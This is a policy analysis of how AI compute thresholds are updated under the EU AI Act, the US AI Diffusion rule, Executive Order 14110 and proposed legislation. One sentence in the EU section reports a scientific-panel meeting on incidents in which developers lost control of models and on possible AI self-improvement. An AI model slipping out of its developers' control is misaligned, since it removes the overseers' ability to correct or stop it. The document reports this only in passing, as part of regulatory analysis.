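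The steadiness of the last column is also mostly an assumption. Call the year's training compute A, and suppose the largest run takes 16% of it, near the middle of the range. Models within a factor of ten of that run share 0.9A. If their average size is 40% of the largest, the number of them is:

0.9A ÷ (0.4 × 0.16A) ≈ 14

A cancels, so growth in computing doesn't affect the count. The count depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else, and the method draws that lead from the same range every year, though the actual lead varies. From 2020 to 2023, the numbers of models within a factor of ten of the largest run were 7, 19, 16 and 11. Kumar and Manning tested their method on those years, and all four counts fell within its 90% intervals, but one interval ran from 5 to 34. For 2024, where they fixed the largest run at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the method's median count was 31.

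That last figure is the most relevant today. When the largest run uses a small share of total compute, many models are close to it in size. The largest publicly known run hasn't grown since the summer of 2025, while spending on AI computing has. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run could well cover more than 15 new models this year, and a regulator that adopts it should plan for twice that number.

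### Dividing by an efficiency index

To keep a threshold at a fixed capability, the formula divides the starting value by an index of algorithmic efficiency. An agency builds the index by choosing a reference level of performance on a set of tests and finding the minimum training compute any model has needed to reach it. If the minimum was 10^26 FLOP in the base year and is 2 × 10^25 now, the index is 5, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes 2 × 10^25.

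The published estimates of this rate are too far apart to base a statute on. After one year, the two ends of Ho's range alone give thresholds of 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24. An index also reflects a better method only after someone has trained a model with it and testers have measured the result, so the model that shows the threshold is too high will already have fallen outside the law.

Legislators can try to avoid that delay by making each developer adjust for its own methods. Suppose the regulator estimates that standard methods need 10^26 FLOP to reach a worrying level of capability. Developers using standard methods would report any run above that amount, and a developer with better methods would also report a smaller run if it expected to reach the same capability. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient as the standard would count a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP as 1.2 × 10^26 and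 have to report it, whereas a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

California legislators considered a threshold of this kind in a May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill for large AI models. The draft, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators later replaced this test with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill that September.

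There are good objections to an efficiency-adjusted threshold. Somebody would have to decide which methods are standard, and revise that as better ones spread. Developers would have to forecast a model's abilities before training it. A more complicated rule is also harder to enforce. A cloud company can count the operations a customer uses, but it can't tell how efficient the customer's algorithms are. Heim and Koessler think "effective compute", their term for training compute adjusted for better algorithms, tracks risk better than raw compute but is much harder to measure. They also think a first filter needs a measure that is easy to take early.

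Another objection is that a reporting duty doesn't need the adjustment, because a simple count of operations will find the most powerful models at any time, if those are all the government wants to hear about. This was persuasive in 2024 but is less so now that, as McCandlish's post revealed, some models at the frontier of capability fall below 10^26 FLOP. For a cap meant to support a long pause in AI development, the problem is that even a well-adjusted threshold would probably only slow progress unless governments also restricted chip production.

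Pistillo and Villalobos propose a narrower adjustment that corrects for particular techniques that save training compute. This is easier to check, since an inspector can establish whether a developer used them. They would allow for a saving of up to about tenfold for models built by reusing an earlier model, as in distillation, so a run of 2 × 10^25 could count as 2 × 10^26. They would count fine-tuning under the American threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer questions can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They acknowledge that these numbers come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, so a statute shouldn't treat them as constants.

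The AI Diffusion rule's instructions for counting operations addressed distillation more directly. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would thus have been above the 10^26 threshold, however little compute its own training used.

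### Following the strongest open-weight model

That rule, issued in January 2025, also contained the only threshold so far to move with open-weight models. It required a licence to export the weights of closed AI models, meaning models whose weights the developer keeps private, if they were trained with 10^26 operations or more. The requirement applied worldwide, with exceptions for certain companies and countries. It did not cover models with published weights.

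A note to the rule's control list also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced open-weight model. "Match" meant equal capability on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and the estimate had to assume the most efficient published training methods. The threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, so the threshold started there. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, described the note as letting the threshold "float upwards".

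The threshold could only rise. The note said that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", to give exporters certainty. Suppose a company publishes a model whose abilities would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The threshold rises to 3 × 10^26. A year later, better published methods reach the same abilities with 3 × 10^25, but the threshold stays where it is. A closed developer could then use those methods in a run of 2.9 × 10^26, build something far stronger than the published model, and export it without a licence. The bureau gave up accuracy for predictability, and the threshold would have become less accurate every year.

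An exporter could work out the threshold itself, using the bureau's guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask the bureau to classify the model. The rule did not specify which benchmarks to use or how to combine them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find it hard to classify their own models.

The formula makes sense for export controls, which exist to keep rivals from getting something they lack, but much less sense for safety duties, because a dangerous closed model is no safer when an equally dangerous one is free online. Any developer could also raise the threshold by publishing one strong model, or one trained to do well on the chosen benchmarks without being as capable as its scores suggest.

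The formula was never tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told them that the new administration would not enforce the rule. The bureau cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries, not the moving threshold. A press release can't repeal a regulation, and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 2026 decision by lawyers at Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The formal repeal came in a broader rule on chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues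 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By then the formula had been law for 22 months, and officials had not enforced it for the last 18. A formula in an agency's rule lasts only as long as the agency wants it to. One in a statute is harder to repeal, but officials can still decline to enforce it.

### What officials still have to decide

Even the merger formula began with a political choice of index. If Congress had tied the thresholds to consumer prices, they would have kept their real value but risen more slowly than the economy, and more mergers would have needed review. The choice matters far more for compute, because the candidate indexes would move the threshold in opposite directions. An efficiency index also needs upkeep, because somebody has to replace each test once leading models reach the maximum score. Whoever picks the new tests can raise or lower the threshold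 while appearing only to maintain the statistics.

The regulator regains some discretion when developers keep training compute secret, because it has to estimate the figure. Suppose the largest run in the earlier example really used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the regulator estimated it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's estimates of this kind are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in either direction could put a threshold of one tenth of the largest run anywhere from 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would cover four of the five models at the low end and two at the high end, so whoever makes the estimate effectively decides who is regulated. The median of the three largest runs is more robust, because overestimating the largest run doesn't affect it, though an error in the second-largest still does. Public data also arrives late. Models reach Epoch AI's database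 some months after release, so Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit.

The regulator could demand confidential reports instead. This would clearly be more accurate, but outsiders could no longer check the result, and the threshold could reveal confidential figures. If the law sets the threshold at one tenth of the largest run and the regulator announces 5 × 10^25, every competitor learns that the largest run was 5 × 10^26. Competitors would learn much less if the regulator had to round the threshold to fixed values such as 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, and small errors would usually leave it unchanged. The law should set the rounding rule in advance, since rounding up or down can decide whether a company is covered.

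Some errors will emerge only after the threshold has taken effect, for example when a developer restates its compute. The simplest rule is to correct the next threshold and leave past ones unchanged. Otherwise a company that relied on the published number could be in breach for a run it has already finished. A developer that understated its own compute shouldn't get that protection.

There also has to be a way to correct drafting mistakes, such as one in the AI Diffusion rule. The rule let companies build on a published model without a licence as long as the extra training stayed below a limit. That limit was 25% of a reference amount or a fixed number of operations, whichever was higher. The explanatory text gave the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, but the rule itself gave it as 2.5 × 10^25. An agency can correct a mistake like this in its own rule with a short notice. If the mistake is in a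 statute, companies have to wait for the legislature unless someone else has the power to correct it.

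## Delegated acts: how the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the 10^25 compute threshold by adopting a delegated act. A delegated act becomes law unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects within a few months. The Commission has had this power since 1 August 2024 and has not yet used it.

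### What crossing 10^25 changes

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can't measure these capabilities before training ends, so Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict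 access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in detail, so they can learn this very early. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins, when there is no finished model to test, a developer already knows it will cross the threshold.

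When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines tie this argument to the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission rejects the argument as insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

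A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be covered, because the duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities and compute is only one way to establish them. A company whose model matched the best in the world with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would still have to notify. But it would have little reason to conclude that its own model qualified, and the Commission would have to prove that it did. The threshold therefore mostly determines who has the burden of proof, so a badly set one does less harm in Europe than under a law where the threshold alone determines who is covered.

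### The wording of Article 51(3)

The one-sentence updating clause provides that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators in light of technological developments, "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art.

"Shall" makes this a duty, whereas Article 52 only empowers the Commission to amend the criteria for designating individual models. The Commission has described its duty more loosely, writing in its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it "may update the threshold".

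The words "when necessary" in Article 51(3) remove much of the obligation that "shall" creates. The clause has no date, review interval or measurable trigger like the 5% population change in the Digital Services Act. Legislators set deadlines when they want a delegated act by a certain time. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act to require a delegated act on overlapping product-safety rules by 2 August 2027, but they left Article 51(3) without a date.

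The clause gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant technological developments. Because these are only examples, the Commission could also cite the growing share of computation that developers spend on reinforcement learning. It would have more trouble citing a shortage of staff to examine models, which isn't a technological development. The recital behind the clause also mentions "industrial" changes, but a recital only helps to interpret an article and can't extend it.

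The 2024 questions and answers indicate more clearly than the clause whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission wrote there that an update would ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", which supports Heim and Koessler's reading that it should follow the frontier.

The power to supplement benchmarks and indicators may be more useful than the power to change the number. If a delegated act provided that any model above a certain score on a set of difficult tests has high-impact capabilities, it would cover an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP without lowering the compute threshold for other models. The tests would need regular replacement, and nobody could apply them before training, so they would work best alongside the compute threshold. The word "supplement" also implies adding to the existing measures rather than replacing them, so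 abolishing the compute presumption would almost certainly require a new law.

### From draft to binding number

Article 97 of the act governs the procedure. The Future of Life Institute's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, an online edition of the relevant chapter, shows the original wording next to the version amended in 2026.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI | None |
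| Consultation | Experts chosen by each member state | None |
| Adoption | The Commission, which immediately notifies Parliament and Council | None |
| Objection | Parliament or Council | Three months, or six if either extends the period |
| Entry into force | Nobody, if neither has objected | The date in the act |

While preparing a draft, the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society. The Commission also normally publishes draft delegated acts for four weeks of public comment. The national experts advise but have no vote, so a government that opposes the new threshold has to persuade the Commission or gather support for an objection.

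Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but not amend it. If the Commission adopts 10^26 and most members of Parliament would prefer 3 × 10^25, they can only accept 10^26 or reject it and keep 10^25. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, not just of those voting, or a qualified majority in the Council. A qualified majority depends on the number of countries and their population, so France and Germany, which have pressed for a higher threshold, could not block a lower one on their own.

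The objection period can be shorter than three months if Parliament and Council both tell the Commission that they won't object. If one of them extends it to six months, the compute used in the largest training runs will probably have more than doubled by the time it ends. But the steps without a time limit matter more, because the Commission has had the power for 28 months, and an objection period of three to six months after adoption can't explain a delay that long.

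Article 97 doesn't require a transition period either. A delegated act that lowered the threshold could cover models already on the market as soon as it took effect. One that raised it would leave some models below the threshold after their providers had notified the Commission. Article 52 allows providers to request a reassessment only if the Commission designated their model individually, so a delegated act that raised the threshold should also specify what happens to models already classified as having systemic risk.

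Either Parliament or Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published, or on a later date set in the decision, and delegated acts already in force remain valid. The threshold would then stay at its latest value until legislators amended the AI Act. The power also has a five-year term, which ends in summer 2029. The Commission must report on the power nine months before then, and it renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or Council objects at least three months before the term ends.

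### Limits on the power, and on doing nothing

Delegated acts are based on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets legislators delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law and requires them to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The EU's Court of Justice treats a choice as essential if it requires weighing conflicting interests in a way that should be left to elected legislators.

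The Commission can clearly change the 10^25 threshold to keep up with technology, since legislators stated that purpose in the act. It could not redefine high-impact capabilities, and it probably could not set the threshold so high that the presumption never applied. An increase meant mainly to spare European companies would be easier to challenge in court, because Article 51(3) doesn't mention economic aims. The Commission could reduce that risk by justifying the number with technical evidence, whatever its other motives.

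Article 265 of the same treaty allows a member state, Parliament or the Council to sue the Commission, or another EU institution, if it fails to act when it has a duty to. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution hasn't defined its position after two months, the claimant has another two months to go to court. Private companies and campaign groups have much less chance of forcing the Commission to act, because they can generally sue only over measures that would affect them directly.

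In 2015, Sweden won a case against the Commission over an overdue delegated act. An EU law on biocides had required the Commission to adopt a delegated act with criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first had to assess the economic impact. The EU's General Court rejected that argument and ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, nearly four years late.

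A similar case about the compute threshold would be much weaker. Sweden could point to a deadline, but a claimant here would have to show that an update had become "necessary" and that the Commission had no reasonable ground to think otherwise. The claimant could cite as evidence that Recital 111 calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change over time, and that the largest publicly known training run used about 50 times that much compute. But the Commission could answer that there are reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, so leaving it alone is defensible. Even a successful claimant would win only a ruling that the Commission must act, not a ruling on what the threshold should be.

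### Changing who is covered without changing the number

The Commission can designate individual models as posing systemic risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the criteria in Annex XIII of the act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and training compute. The Commission also considers the model's types of input and output, benchmark performance, and number of users. It says in an FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

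Under one criterion in the annex, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. A copy of last year's best model that was cheap to train could therefore still qualify if enough businesses have access to it. The Commission can amend the annex's criteria through another delegated act, under the same procedure as for the compute threshold.

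Designation requires evidence about a particular model. The European Commission has adopted rules on how it can request access to a model for an evaluation and involve independent experts. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. Designation can only add models to the category. A model above 10^25 can be removed only if its provider makes a convincing argument, so the Commission can't use designation to exempt a whole group of older models.

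The Commission may also act after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a panel of 60 independent experts, mostly academics, with renewable two-year terms. They include specialists in measuring compute. Under *Article 90*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

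An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which reproduces the panel's rules. With 60 members, that means 31. The AI Office then has two weeks to process a complete alert, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), and may close it without taking measures. The panel can draw attention to a model quickly, but it can't place one in the category.

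The panel also has no guaranteed role in changing the threshold. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult national experts under Article 97, but not the panel, even though it has the relevant technical knowledge. The AI Office can ask for the panel's advice. In October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models and whether AI systems could soon improve themselves.

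According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the Commission planned in the summer of 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts until its own enforcement powers began a year later. But recruitment ran until September 2025, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the panel's appointment only in June 2026. The panel therefore seems not to have been in place to issue alerts for most of the year before those powers began.

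Guidelines on counting compute give the Commission a quicker and less visible way to change which models the threshold covers. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold, but the model falls below it if the compute for synthetic data doesn't count. The act's recitals count synthetic data generation, so the Commission can't exclude it entirely. But it still has to decide many details, such as whether to count compute used to generate data that is later discarded.

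Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They also compare the usual rule of thumb, based on parameters and tokens, with a method that multiplies the number of chips by their speed, running time and actual rate of use. For Llama 3.1-405B, the rule of thumb comes within about 6% of a more detailed calculation. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by a factor of two. They recommend that developers report both figures so officials can look for discrepancies.

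In its proposals for the 2025 guidelines, the AI Office suggested treating a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification used more than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The office knew of no existing modification that large, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service. If the Commission raised the main threshold to 10^26, a rule of this form would automatically raise the cutoff for modifications tenfold too.

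Guidelines don't bind the courts, which ultimately decide what the act means. But companies will normally follow the guidelines, and neither Parliament nor the Council has a chance to object to them. A legislator who wants control over changes to the threshold should also want some control over the counting rule.

### The case for 10^26

The study by Erben and colleagues contains the most detailed advice on updating the European threshold. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published it in 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts. The editors state that the study represents neither the Commission's position nor their own.

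The study recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. It argues that regulators should use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 covers too many others, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The intervals for its forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide for planning the AI Office's staffing, but even its low end is above the target of 10 to 20 models.

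They also recommend a review twice a year, covering the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in capability and evidence on algorithmic efficiency. They want officials to set each threshold with the next six months in mind, which at the growth rates of the time meant allowing for a doubling of training compute. Since a training run takes two to six months, they also want the Commission to publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall. The forecast wouldn't bind the Commission, but it would help developers plan.

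This six-monthly schedule fits poorly with Article 97. If Parliament or Council extended the objection period, a threshold adopted after one review would take effect around the time of the next, and the national consultation would add further delay. Two reviews a year are feasible, but two changes a year would require Parliament and Council to confirm early, almost every time, that they will not object. The Commission could instead set several future thresholds in one delegated act, so that legislators would examine them together. Article 51(3) does not clearly rule this out, though the Commission would have to explain how a future threshold reflects the state of the art.

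The argument for 10^26 has weakened since 2025. It assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, but current central estimates have efficiency growing faster. The paper making the argument described two developments that could defeat its approach. Developers might improve existing models through later training that uses little compute, or efficiency gains might outpace the growth of training runs. The paper reported no sign of the first at the time and treated the second as more pressing. There is now evidence of both, including the way OpenAI trained GPT-5.

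Sam McCandlish's post implies that if the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 this year, it would have had to prove the capabilities of most of Anthropic's 2026 models or designate them one by one. McCandlish didn't disclose how many of them are above 10^25, but the lower threshold must cover at least as many as 10^26 would. Its drawback is that it also covers many models that are far from the frontier. A better update now would probably keep 10^25, add capability benchmarks for efficient models below it, and make it easier for providers of older models to leave the category.

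### The record since early 2026

In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by MLex. The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority in the note. This order was odd, because those criteria would matter more if the Commission raised the threshold and had to designate capable models below it individually.

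The Commission can review the threshold without committing to change it. As of April it had made no such commitment, although Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

Legislators then had an opportunity to change the threshold themselves through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026 and the Council's on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and banned certain uses of AI to make sexual images.

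The amendments did not change the compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no changes to Articles 51, 52 or 90 or to Annex XIII. Article 97 changed only because legislators gave the Commission two new powers to adopt delegated acts, on subjects unrelated to general-purpose models. Another amendment requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, which could weaken the argument that the threshold must rise because officials can't handle so many models.

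The Commission's enforcement powers began six days later with the threshold still at 10^25. No delegated act changing it had appeared by early December 2026. An act adopted later that month could not take effect before March 2027 unless Parliament and the Council both agreed not to object. Either could also delay it until June.

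## Agency rulemaking: the US Commerce Department, federal bills and South Korea

The nearest US equivalent of a delegated act is a regulation. Congress passes a statute authorising an agency to issue binding rules, which the agency can then change without going back to Congress. No federal statute yet gives an agency this power over a compute threshold for AI safety duties. The closest the country has come is a presidential order that lasted less than 15 months and a bill that will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

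### The updating power in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report on their development of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models powerful enough to threaten national security or public safety. Section 4.2(b) left the Commerce Department to decide exactly which models and computing clusters the reporting duties covered. The department had to define the technical conditions and then update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until it did so, these interim figures applied:

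| What the company had | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

The thresholds for clusters and general models were fairly consistent with each other. A cluster at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full rated speed, or in about a month at the speeds real training runs reach.

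The department could choose the whole set of technical conditions, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out. For example, it could have replaced training compute with a benchmark score or used both.

The department never completed any of the definitions. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. Companies would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The proposal would have raised the networking speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and had no separate threshold for biological models. Public comments closed on 11 October. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule,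 so the interim figures were the only ones that ever applied.

A statute with the same wording would have survived the change of president, because only Congress can repeal one. The new administration could still have delayed the updates or declined to enforce the duties, as it did with the AI Diffusion rule. But the power to update would have remained in law for a later administration to use.

A finished regulation would have been easier to remove than a statute but harder to remove than the order. The bureau based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry. A final rule would have had the same legal basis, so the bureau would have had to issue another rule to repeal the first. An agency that gets its power to update thresholds from an order should therefore finish its first rule quickly, even if the rule's numbers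 are rough.

### Notice and comment, step by step

Most federal regulations go through notice and comment, a procedure Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites comments from anyone. It must then answer the significant comments and publish a final rule with its reasons.

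| Step | Who acts | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a proposal | The agency | No limit, usually months |
| Review of the proposal | White House regulatory office | Up to 90 days, which can be extended |
| Comments | The public | 30 to 60 days |
| Answering comments and revising | The agency | Months, sometimes years |
| Review of the final rule | White House regulatory office | Up to 90 days, which can be extended |
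| Waiting period after publication | Nobody | At least 30 days, or 60 for major rules |

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews only rules of some economic or political importance. A compute threshold that determines which large AI companies must undergo audits would probably qualify. *Legal Considerations* estimates that the review typically adds several months, and that an agency takes several months to several years to get from the notice to the final rule.

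An agency can skip the notice, the waiting period or both if it has "good cause", meaning that the normal steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the waiting period for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. But courts read the exception narrowly, and it is hard to present a threshold that becomes outdated at a roughly known rate as an emergency. The agency would have a better argument that the steps are unnecessary if Congress wrote a formula that left it nothing to decide. Comments could not change the result, so the agency could publish the new number each year, as the Federal Trade Commission does for merger thresholds.

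Congress can also shorten or remove the comment period for a particular rule, exempt the rule from White House review or give the agency a deadline. A deadline is probably the most useful of these for a compute threshold, since the agency controls the slowest steps in the table.

Congress can also cancel a finished rule by passing a resolution of disapproval, which the president must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new statute allows it. If Congress rejected an increase in the threshold to 10^27, it would be uncertain whether the agency could still set it at 5 × 10^26.

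### Review by the courts

A company harmed by a rule can ask a federal court to set the rule aside. The court checks that the agency followed the procedure, stayed within its powers and gave a reasonable explanation. Suppose an agency lowers a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 because training has become more efficient. The judges would ask whether the agency had considered the main estimates of the rate of improvement, which vary widely, and explained its choice, but they would not pick a rate themselves.

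The agency must also answer serious objections raised in public comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution rule while the case continued, largely because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly answered one such objection. AI developers know far more about their own training runs than any agency does, so they can raise objections that officials will struggle to answer.

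If a court sets a rule aside, the previous threshold normally returns. This can happen years after the rule was issued. The Supreme Court decided in *Corner Post*, also in 2024, that the six-year period for suing starts when the rule first injures the claimant, so a company founded in 2032 could challenge a threshold from 2027.

Lowering a threshold exposes an agency to much more legal risk than raising it. Companies newly covered by a lower threshold can easily show an injury, whereas an increase mostly relieves companies. A campaign group that considers the increase dangerous would have to show concrete harm to itself or its members, which is difficult when the harm is a small added chance of a disaster. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to prefer high thresholds, regardless of the evidence.

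### How much Congress can leave to the agency

A definition can be in the statute, in a regulation or in both. An agency can usually change its own definition more quickly than Congress can amend a law, and it can hire specialists. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is more likely to survive a court challenge, because several grounds for striking down a regulation don't apply to a statute. *Legal Considerations* suggests using both, with a general definition in the statute and a detailed one that the agency updates.

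That approach depends on clear wording, especially since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable, a practice called Chevron deference. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and follow the agency only as far as its reasoning persuades them.

A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and had defined the term loosely. In 2010 the department specified that the term covered motors from a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's reading as reasonable. Today the court would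 choose the better of the two readings, and the department could well lose.

A statute that expressly gives an agency the power to set a number mostly avoids this problem. In *Loper Bright*, the Court recognised that Congress may delegate such choices, and said that judges should then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A clause such as "the agency may by regulation change the quantity of computing power in this definition" should therefore be safe. A law modelled on the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 would be weaker, because that draft gave no official the power to convert its capability test into a number for later years. An agency that published a number anyway would have to argue that Congress had implicitly given it that power.

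Two constitutional doctrines also matter. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. This test is easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. The Court kept the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, though some lawyers had expected it to adopt a stricter one. The challengers argued that Congress should have capped the fees that telephone companies pay into a subsidy fund, but the Court did not require a numerical cap. A compute statute that states a clear purpose for the threshold should pass easily, even if it sets no maximum or minimum.

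The major questions doctrine is a greater danger. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, when it rejected an agency's claim to broad power over carbon emissions from power plants. An agency is fairly safe adjusting a number that Congress told it to adjust, but less safe replacing that number with a different kind of test. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an agency that has regulated by compute for ten years when a new kind of AI system reaches advanced capabilities with little training compute. If the agency added a capability test to cover the new system, a court might find that Congress had never clearly allowed this expansion.

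The example was hypothetical when the institute published it in 2024, but Sam McCandlish's post about Anthropic's models describes a milder version of it. Legislators who think compute may stop working as a measure should therefore name the alternatives in the statute. A general power to update "technical conditions", like the one in Executive Order 14110, covers more possibilities but is easier to challenge.

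The final version of SB 1047 set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations until 2027 and then let a state agency choose the number. If the agency missed the date, the old number would have continued. But the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, lowering the compute threshold would have brought in no more models, because the cost test would have excluded them.

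US chemicals law uses a list instead of a number that needs updating. The Environmental Protection Agency lists chemicals that companies make or have made in the country, and a company needs clearance before it makes one that isn't on the list. For AI, an agency could list the models whose risks it understands and apply extra duties only to models that go beyond those. Older models would lose the extra duties one by one as the agency listed them. But the agency would have to decide whether a new model is like a listed one, which would probably require a measure such as compute or test scores.

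### The FRONTIER Act's power to increase

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a federal agency express power over the compute threshold. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan, an online database of bills. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

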